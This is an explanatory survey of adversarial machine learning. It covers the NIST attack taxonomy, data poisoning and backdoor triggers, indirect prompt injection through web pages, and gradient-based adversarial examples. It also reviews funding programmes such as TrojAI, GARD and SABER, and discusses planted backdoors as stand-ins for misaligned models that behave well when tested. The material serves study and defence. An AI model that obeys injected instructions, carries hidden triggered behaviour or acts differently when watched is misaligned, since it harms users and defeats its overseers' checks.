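# Research priorities on data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks on machine learning

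## What the attacks are and how they are classified

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. A machine learning model's behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions written by programmers, so an attacker can interfere with the examples, the finished model, or the inputs that people give it in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

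### How a model learns

An image classifier might be trained to sort photographs of road signs. Its training data is a set of photographs, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values, computes a score for each kind of sign, and predicts the kind with the highest score. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A loss function measures the error in each prediction, which is low when the correct label has a high score and high when a wrong label does. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that would, and repeats this many thousands of times.

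A classifier *f* with weights *θ* is trained on photographs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Training searches for the *θ* that minimizes the average of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ), where *L* is the loss. The formula has no term for whether a label is true, so a false label affects the weights as much as a true one. Anyone who holds *θ* fixed can also use calculus to work out which pixels in a photograph to change to increase the loss.

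Language models learn in the same way from text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to write labels. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues use the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example. Developers first train the model on a small set of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

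Those stages use very different amounts of data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of pretraining text, which is more than any developer can read. Post-training datasets are far smaller and of higher quality, but they often come from large numbers of hired or volunteer contributors, any of whom could be hostile.

### One classifier, three attacks

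An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, and using one is an evasion attack. To attack the road-sign classifier, the attacker starts with a photograph *x* of a stop sign and looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) is "speed limit". The attack is targeted if the attacker wants that specific answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The attack changes only the input, not the training photographs or the weights. The change can also be physical. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

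In data poisoning, the attacker acts before the classifier is trained, by adding photographs to the training set or changing some that are already there. The owner then trains the classifier without knowing about the tampering. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit". Enough of them make the classifier unreliable on stop signs in general, while a few well-chosen ones may cause an error on one particular sign without affecting the rest. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, because an unaltered photograph now produces the error.

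Sometimes the attacker cannot set the labels. Makers of malware detectors, for instance, collect files that anyone may submit, then label them with antivirus software. An attacker has to craft files that harm the detector when it trains on them with their correct labels. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack on image classifiers, dates from 2017. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same method applied to road signs. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2019. The testers placed a sign on a street scene,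 added a coloured polygon as the trigger, and changed the label. A classifier trained on enough of these images learns to recognise ordinary stop signs but to classify stop signs with the polygon as something else. An attacker using this method acts twice, first by altering the training data and then, perhaps months later, by putting the polygon on a sign.

One of the two measures of such an attack's outcome is clean accuracy, which is how often the model is right on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Poisoning that aims at general damage lowers it, so Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable by routine monitoring. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so a buyer who tests the classifier on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong.

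The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it means little without knowing what counted as an attempt. TrojAI's testers built many triggers that worked on only one kind of sign. They also trained the classifier on other signs with the same polygon and correct labels, so that the polygon would not affect how it classified them. If such a trigger always works on stop signs, and stop signs are one of five equally common kinds, its success rate is 100% over stop signs but 20% over all signs. Untargeted attacks also score higher than targeted ones, since more outcomes count as success. With language models, the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth, so reports should give the number of tries alongside the success rate.

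### The NIST taxonomy

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can change and knows. Without one, the claim that a defence works has no definite meaning, because a defence that works against an outsider who sends odd photographs may do nothing against a supplier who trained the classifier.

The most widely used vocabulary for threat models in this field comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Its guidance is voluntary. In the March 2025 edition of that guidance, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

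The type of system is either predictive, like the road-sign classifier, or generative, like a chatbot or an image generator. The stage is either training or deployment. Three of the attacker's goals follow the traditional divisions of computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of its intended output. An attack on privacy, traditionally called "confidentiality", extracts information about the training data or the model. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon.

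An attacker of a predictive system may have five capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the inputs in use, or the source code, and query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. The taxonomy lists a sixth, "label limit", which is really a restriction, because the attacker can plant training samples but cannot choose their labels. These capabilities make possible the following main attacks on predictive systems.

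| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Inputs, sometimes with query access only | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, usually without the labels | Integrity, on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Training data and inputs | Integrity, on inputs with the trigger |
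| Model poisoning | Training | The model's weights | Availability or integrity |
| Energy-latency attack (inputs that use up time and power) | Deployment | Query access | Availability |
| Membership inference (was this record in the training data?) | Deployment | Query access | Privacy |
| Model extraction (recovering the architecture or weights) | Deployment | Query access | Privacy |

Experiments differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and has to learn by querying the system. These queries reveal much more if the system returns a score for every class than if it returns only the winning label. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in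 between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights.

An attacker's knowledge and capability are separate. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its weights and alter their own copy, but cannot alter the copy that a hospital is running.

Black-box attackers can also use white-box methods indirectly. An attacker with no inside knowledge of the target can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of the substitute to develop an attack, and then try it on the target, often successfully. For language models, open-weight models are convenient substitutes for closed ones.

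However, attackers may not need any of this. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation. White-box results, which are the right evidence for what a determined expert could do to a system, are therefore rather poor evidence of the attacks it currently faces.

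### Prompt injection and the supply chain

Two kinds of attack on generative systems do not fit the road-sign example well. One is prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. It exploits the fact that a language model receives the developer's instructions and everybody else's text in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

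The NIST scheme classifies prompt injection as a deployment-stage attack and divides it by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text directly. It belongs to a larger family of "direct prompting attacks", which also includes jailbreaks, which aim to get round restrictions on a model's output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker uses a capability called "resource control" to plant the text in a web page or document that the system will later fetch for someone else, and the victim is often the user. Both kinds appear under several attacker goals, since a planted instruction can disable a search tool, falsify a summary or send out private data.

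Supply-chain attacks come through something the developer obtained from others. Many companies build on a model that another organisation trained, and the supplier may have tampered with it. Attackers can also tamper with data. Publishers of some large datasets distribute lists of web addresses rather than the content itself, so an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and change what later downloaders receive. Vassilev and colleagues count supply-chain attacks as machine learning attacks only when they exploit the way models learn from data, and leave ordinary software sabotage to general security guides.

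That restriction is one of the changes from the previous edition, which NIST labels 2023 although it appeared in January 2024. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), as that edition is titled, already used the five dimensions and the division into predictive and generative AI. Its supply-chain chapter, however, had a section on deserialization, a conventional software flaw in which opening a saved model file can run an attacker's code. The 2025 edition drops that section and covers data poisoning and model poisoning under separate headings. It also drops the section on "abuse violations" under indirect prompt injection. NIST had described abuse attacks as putting false information into a legitimate source, such as a web page, that an AI system then absorbs. Misuse enablement, now a goal in its own right, differs because the person getting round the restrictions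 is usually the user.

Other additions in 2025 include sections on AI agents, benchmarks, and evasion and poisoning outside the laboratory. Each attack also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. NIST has since flagged an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone building on the identifiers should check for corrections. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published under the same title on 9 November 2026, is still organised by stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

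### Where the categories blur

Poisoning is a way to tamper with a model, and a backdoor is one of the things an attacker might put in it. Either can occur without the other, although people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Many poisoning attacks involve no backdoor. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers trained the filter on emails labelled as spam that contained many words from legitimate email, until it began rejecting legitimate email. This made the filter unusable without a trigger or any hidden behaviour. Targeted poisoning doesn't need a trigger either, because the model gets the chosen input wrong without the attacker altering that input.

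Reese and colleagues list two ways of planting a backdoor without changing the owner's training data, so inspecting the training images would not reveal either. An attacker with access to the weights can change them directly, and one who designs the model can build the backdoor into its architecture, for instance in one of the simple functions that every signal inside the network passes through.

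NIST's glossary defines a backdoor attack as a kind of poisoning attack, which is consistent only because it uses "poisoning" for any interference with training, including changes to the weights. It also defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but lists the term as possibly interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", its term for the trigger. This is slightly confusing because the modification and the trigger are different objects, and defenders look for them in different ways.

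The stages also overlap. Poisoning is classed as a training-stage attack, but in all the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the system was already in use and still training on the data it received. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone fed variants of a ransomware family to the malware-checking service VirusTotal.

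The same web page can be used for both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. If an attacker publishes a page containing a malicious instruction and a chatbot fetches it to answer a question, the attack is an injection and affects that conversation. If a developer collects the page for pretraining, the attack is poisoning and may affect everyone who uses the resulting model.

The NIST index lists "supply chain attacks" at the top level beside availability, integrity and privacy, although the first is a way to gain access to a system and the others are kinds of harm.

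TrojAI faced a harder version of the problem because its testers had to mark detectors right or wrong. Their working definition of a backdoor was something that makes a network behave in a specific way when its input contains a specific trigger. Reese and colleagues explain why this was not enough. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may contain a backdoor, or it may have been trained badly. A patch that reliably flips the answer may be a planted trigger, or an adversarial example that the detector's search has found in a clean network. The two look much alike, and other researchers have used adversarial perturbations as triggers, which removes even the difference in appearance.

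The cases differ in whether someone put the behaviour there, so the report's summary describes trojans as malicious and intentionally embedded. But a detector has access only to the finished model, and the weights contain no separate trace of intent.

The testers responded by building the models themselves, so that they knew each model's history, and by making the clean ones as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This made planted triggers easier to distinguish from accidental weaknesses, but did not separate them completely. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, and many were simple misclassifications. Some models also acquired trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data, which the programme called natural trojans. TrojAI's definition therefore works well for scoring detectors on models of known origin, but someone who has downloaded a model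 of unknown origin can apply only the behavioural half of it.

### Sorting by weakness

The attacker's intention may not matter much to the owner of a system. A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker appears is dangerous whoever is responsible. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, starts from roughly this position. It examines what could go wrong in each component of a generative system, from training data and tokenization through the layers of the network to the user interfaces, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability.

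RAND classifies the weaknesses that attackers can exploit, whereas NIST classifies the attacks themselves. One weakness may allow several attacks. For example, unverified training data is a single weakness in RAND's terms, but Vassilev and colleagues would distinguish availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning according to what the attacker did with the data.

Alhajjar and colleagues also use their classification by component to identify where risk is concentrated. They rate training data as the greatest overall risk, because a flaw introduced there persists in every deployment of the model. The main points of exposure are user-facing parts, such as the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and the systems that fetch documents for it. They therefore recommend spending first on controls for data and retrieved text.

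They also argue that most of the 31 classes differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. A programmer can correct the faulty line in a conventional program and send out an update, but a weakness that arose from the statistics of the training data has no faulty line, may survive into the next version, and can often be only partly repaired. The argument is persuasive for poisoning and adversarial examples. It is less persuasive for classes like the deserialization flaw, which a software update can fix, so the number of classes is a poor measure of how much of the danger is new in kind.

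Someone designing an experiment or comparing two published defences needs NIST's dimensions, because the result depends on what the attacker knew and could do. A company deciding where to put its safeguards will get more from a scheme that lists weak components. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a long-standing public catalogue of software weaknesses that now includes a view for AI and machine learning, meant partly for teachers and for researchers looking for gaps.

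The RAND report calls for clear criteria for entering AI weaknesses in such catalogues, so that organisations can handle them with the processes they already use for other flaws. Some AI vendors lack part of those processes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% had a policy that explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

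## What funders have paid for

In February 2019, two US government research agencies announced programmes on attacks against machine learning. TrojAI, from the intelligence agency IARPA, dealt with backdoors already inside a model. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), from DARPA, which funds research for the US military, dealt mainly with deceptive inputs but also covered poisoned training data. By 2025 a private funder, Open Philanthropy, was also offering money for work on backdoors.

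### TrojAI and the finished model

IARPA published the call for proposals for its TrojAI programme in May 2019, and work began in 2020. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Four other organisations, including NIST, handled the testing. The page gives no budget.

The agency was worried about an adversary who plants a backdoor and can then produce the trigger in the field. In its example, a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but someone has secretly trained it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or at least appear only when the adversary wants it to, so that the owner doesn't notice the errors.

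IARPA asked for software that would estimate whether a finished model contained a backdoor. It considered protecting the training data impractical, since developers rely on vast public datasets that nobody can monitor, and often start from a model that somebody else has published online. A backdoor in that model may survive retraining for a new purpose. Reese and colleagues add that an organisation buying a model often cannot see the training data. Finding the poisoned examples in a dataset was outside the initial scope, although the teams did a little work on it.

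This choice made sense for an agency that buys models from contractors, but it was narrow. TrojAI had little to offer a developer who had the training data and could search it for poison.

IARPA judged the work by competition. In each round the testers built a mixture of clean and backdoored models, ran the contractors' detectors on models the contractors had not seen, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and software that looks for malware in PDF files. The programme added large language models only in April 2024, because it needed open weights and Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, was among the first to provide them. Outsiders could also enter, though Reese and colleagues concede that the programme involved the wider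 research community less than they had hoped.

In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. An owner who detects a backdoor but cannot remove it can throw the model away, though that is a poor option if the model was expensive to build. The competitions on removal did not run until June and October 2024. In the final report, dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. They advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering during use and continuous monitoring, most of which the programme had not funded.

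### GARD and deceptive inputs

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a call for proposals dated 12 February 2019, described pessimism among researchers and an arms race in which attackers beat each new defence soon after its publication. The most promising method was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. But it was slow, and it protected only against changes of the kind and size that the developer had allowed for. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work on defences against specific attacks.

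The programme was planned to last 48 months and had three groups. The first had to develop theory explaining what makes a model vulnerable, measures of robustness, and limits on what a defence can achieve. The second had to build general defences and identify where they fail. The third had to build a testbed that other organisations could use. No organisation could hold awards for both defence and testing, because it would then be evaluating its own defences.

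Every defence team had to protect classifiers of still images, as well as classifiers of audio, video or both. Teams could defend against deceptive inputs, poisoned training data or both, and backdoors were to be added to the tests in the second phase. The planned attackers ranged from one with full knowledge of the model to a "blind" one who could not query it. Some attacks had to take place in the physical world, because a defence that protects only the digital image cannot stop an attack that uses a sticker on a street sign.

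DARPA excluded privacy attacks, ordinary cybersecurity, robustness to random noise, and methods that only detect attacks. It also excluded military systems and data, on the grounds that the programme was basic research. Teams could not invent new attacks. The testers would use published ones and add others as they appeared. This kept the tests comparable, but a defence could pass without facing an attack designed specifically to beat it, unless somebody outside the programme published one or the testers adapted one.

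The call is unusual in giving numerical targets. Let *N* be the accuracy of an undefended system when nobody is attacking it, and *P* its accuracy under attack. Let *B* be the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA used two scores:

- recovery = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores
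- improvement = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*), the gain from the new defence as a multiple of the gain from the old one.

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 30%, and a new one to 70%. Recovery is then 60/80, or 0.75, and improvement is 60/20, or 3. The teams had to exceed these values:

| Phase | Recovery, all inputs | Improvement, images | Improvement, sound and video |
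|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The recovery targets are easy to interpret, and the last one is very ambitious. The improvement targets are odder, because the score depends as much on the state of earlier research as on the quality of the new work. If the old image defence already restored half of the lost accuracy, a new defence that restored all of it would score only 2 and miss the final target of 3. For sound and video, a score of 100 is possible only if the old defence restored less than 1% of what the attack took away. The old defences may have been that weak, since DARPA noted that nobody had yet published a physical attack on audio systems or a defence against one. The agency said it would read both scores alongside other measures, such as how much computing a defence needs.

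DARPA set no award sizes in advance. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. By then DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Other tools are public, and DARPA's *GARD* credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". This compares them only with other defences, and is a much weaker claim than recovering 95% of lost accuracy.

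### SABER and the battlefield

While GARD was under way, Lohn (2020), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged in *Hacking AI* that defenders "appear to be losing". He expected robustness to come mostly from the design of the whole system rather than from better models. A car that misreads a stop sign may still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic, or because it is programmed never to cross a blind junction at speed. On this view, an attack that fools a classifier every time in the laboratory may do little harm in a deployed system.

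DARPA's next programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, tests this idea from the attacker's side. The call, published on 12 March 2025, pays for tools to attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA objects that earlier research usually gives the attacker the model's weights and perfect control of the input. A real attacker has to obtain the weights and make a printed patch work in glare, in bad weather and from a moving vehicle. Published results are therefore an upper limit on what attacks can achieve, and nobody knows how close a real attacker would come to it. DARPA calls the operational risks "largely unknown" on its programme page, *SABER*.

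The plan was for a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, a government team would attack self-driving ground vehicles to slow them on the way to their destination. In the second, it would attack small helicopter-style drones to make their missions fail. Contractors would supply the attack techniques, and one contractor would combine them into a single toolkit. The techniques could be physical, electronic, digital or a combination. DARPA quotes the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that researchers have explored combinations least.

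The attack must work through the AI. Breaking into a vehicle's computer to steal the weights, or to change what its sensors report, is within scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker gets into the store of retraining data and poisons it so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still does well on the test range. Generative AI is not the main focus because DARPA expects other kinds of AI to reach the battlefield sooner.

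The attacking team starts without passwords, weights or hidden access. DARPA qualified this slightly in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It told applicants that the team would receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much difference access makes. That comparison could be the most useful result for researchers elsewhere, because many published experiments assume full access.

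DARPA measures success by the formula

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

where *P* is now the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The *θ* values are weights that say how much each matters. A higher score is better for the attacker. The first experiment in each exercise uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the score should then rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40%.

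A team can reach those targets without doing any more damage. With equal weights and a baseline of 0.6 for all three quantities, the score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Cutting time and cost to 0.34 each while leaving *P* at 0.6 raises the score to about 2.34, the full 40% increase. DARPA wanted a measure that reflects such trade-offs, and a cheap, quick attack is a greater threat than a slow, expensive one. But judging how vulnerable the vehicles are requires *P* by itself.

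For one programme, DARPA requires lead contractors to be US organisations able to handle material classified as secret, and expects some of the work to be at that level. For GARD, it asked theorists for publishable papers and testers for a testbed that outsiders could use, so GARD will probably contribute much more to public knowledge.

### Backdoors as stress tests

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds work on AI, global health and scientific research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced plans to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical AI safety, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April 2025, and late entries faced a higher bar until mid-July.

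Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas as favourites. Four of them are in the group "adversarial machine learning", including "backdoors and other alignment stress tests". The organisation acknowledged that the list was not an objective ranking and leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew.

Open Philanthropy's main fear was misalignment, in which an AI system develops unintended goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. Such a system might behave well whenever it was being tested. Researchers can't be sure of having a natural example to study, so they build an artificial one by planting a backdoor and see whether the usual safety methods catch or correct it. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), compares this to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works.

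Open Philanthropy required projects on attacks to produce backdoors that are hard to detect or remove, for instance because they persist through standard safety training. Projects on either attacks or defences had to assume an attacker with complete access to the model's weights. Open Philanthropy preferred backdoors triggered by a situation rather than a fixed phrase, and ones that produce competent harmful behaviour rather than garbled output. It gave low or possibly no priority to work on attackers with limited powers, such as those who can only mislabel some of the human feedback used in post-training.

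For defence, Open Philanthropy most wanted methods that detect a triggering input while the model is in use. It also saw value in telling backdoored models from clean ones, reconstructing triggers and removing backdoors, but gave all three lower priority because they are so difficult. It was willing to reconsider that priority if a project put enough constraints on the attacker. TrojAI's four years of competitions had been on these three tasks.

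There were no numerical targets like DARPA's. One suggested project was just to check an earlier finding, that adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor and sometimes makes it worse, and to see whether it holds under small changes to the experiment. Such replication costs little, and it matters a good deal when a research area depends on a few striking results.

As first published, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) directed applicants to several other funders active at the time. It listed three schemes at what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute: grants for systemic AI safety, a bounty programme for new evaluations, and a programme for academics.

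Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, invited proposals by 17 May 2026 for projects of one to three years, with one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to $5 million or more (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026) sets out its priorities, which are organised around misalignment and extend to robustness, evaluation and the risks from many AI systems interacting. They include controlled testbeds in which misaligned behaviour reliably emerges, so that researchers can compare methods for dealing with it. Planting backdoors is one way to build such a testbed.

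Schmidt Sciences also warned that it would probably reject new benchmarks and tools without a credible argument that they measure what they should. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* advertised a smaller pilot, which offered between $300,000 and $1 million for methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models.

### Where the reasons diverge

IARPA and Open Philanthropy both funded work on putting backdoors into models and on countering them. IARPA was concerned about backdoors themselves, because a supplier, or someone who had tampered with the supplier's data, might put one in a model that the government was about to use. Open Philanthropy shared that concern but said it was more interested in what goes wrong when nobody is trying to make a model misbehave.

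The difference affects which experiments are realistic. An attacker who can alter only a few web pages is a realistic threat to a company that trains on web data, but a poor stand-in for a hidden aim, which would arise from the training as a whole and could involve any of the weights. Giving the attacker full access makes sense when studying hidden aims or malicious suppliers, but it can make defending against web poisoning look more hopeless than it is.

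Backdoors are also imperfect stand-ins for aims a model acquires by accident, because a detector may succeed by picking up a mark that only planting a backdoor leaves. A failed defence is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If standard training cannot remove a simple backdoor that researchers planted themselves, there is little reason to trust it with something subtler, but a defence that works on planted backdoors might not work on accidental aims. Schmidt Sciences includes a general version of this problem in its open questions, asking what argument would justify relying on a detector outside the settings in which it was tested.

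Defence against outsiders who poison training data seems to have received little funding. TrojAI initially excluded the search for poisoned data, Open Philanthropy gave weak attackers low priority, and SABER funds attacks. Of the programmes described here, only GARD made defence against poisoned data one of its main options, and the Pentagon requested no money for GARD after fiscal 2024. This is a little surprising, given that RAND's study of AI vulnerabilities rated training data as the greatest overall risk.

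### Security's share of the money

The published sums are too incomplete to show what share of AI research funding goes to security. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA had put more than $2 billion into its AI Next campaign since 2018, while GARD's last annual request was only $10 million. The same article describes a request for an additional $310 million in fiscal 2025 for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy technology". Security research could account for much of that money or almost none of it.

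Open Philanthropy's $40 million raises the same difficulty, because the call did not reserve an amount for each area. Counting only the work on backdoors gives a much smaller figure than also counting jailbreaks and the monitoring of untrustworthy models. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by over 50% in 2025 and that it aimed to expand significantly again in 2026, but this growth covers every cause it supports.

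Older estimates, including one from CSET in 2020, are not useful for judging spending in 2026 because they predate ChatGPT, SABER and both philanthropic calls. Total spending on AI has also changed at least as much as spending on securing it.

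## How adversarial examples work and what adversarial training achieves

Someone attacking the road-sign classifier faces the training problem in reverse. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photograph to make the loss large, while keeping the change too small for people to notice or care about. For a photograph *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

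max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the limit on it. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want.

Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. To measure size, researchers treat an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They commonly use three measures:

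- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one number
- ℓ₂, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- ℓ₁, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

Most research on this problem uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, and they fall into ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and models usually take in its images at 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers. The standard ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so the CIFAR-10 limit lets the attacker change every number by up to eight steps.

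Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right under every change within the limit. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still gets right under all of them. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

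### Following the gradient

The quickest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the change

*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*)).

For each number in the image, the gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attack moves every number by the full allowance *ε*, up where that raises the loss and down where it doesn't, then trims any value that falls outside the 0-to-1 range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, explains that taking the sign makes the change as large as the ℓ∞ limit allows. The limit applies to each number separately, so moving one number less doesn't let another move more. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a network misclassified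 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One step works well only if the gradient at the original photograph is a good guide to the loss a little further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, checks the direction as it goes:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image.
3. Move every number by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
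4. Pull any number that has moved further than *ε* from its original value back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

The word "descent" in the name is slightly confusing, because the attack increases the loss by descending its negative. A typical CIFAR-10 setting is ten steps of 2/255 each, which is enough to cross the 16/255-wide range allowed for each pixel value.

Both methods need weights to compute the gradient, either the target's own or those of a substitute model.

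### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it takes 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "stop" if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 0.2, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.03.

Lowering an input with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, reduces the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. One such change is too small to change the answer, but a thousand of them reduce the score by 0.3, from 0.2 to −0.1, and the answer flips.

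The attack depends on every change shifting the output in the same direction. If each input moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.0003 × √1000, or about 0.01. The classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size. This is why tests with random noise provide little evidence of security.

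In general, the attacker can shift a linear score by up to *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the shift would be 3 instead of 0.3. But if the weights shrank to 0.001, the shift would be 0.3 again, so many inputs alone do not make a classifier fragile.

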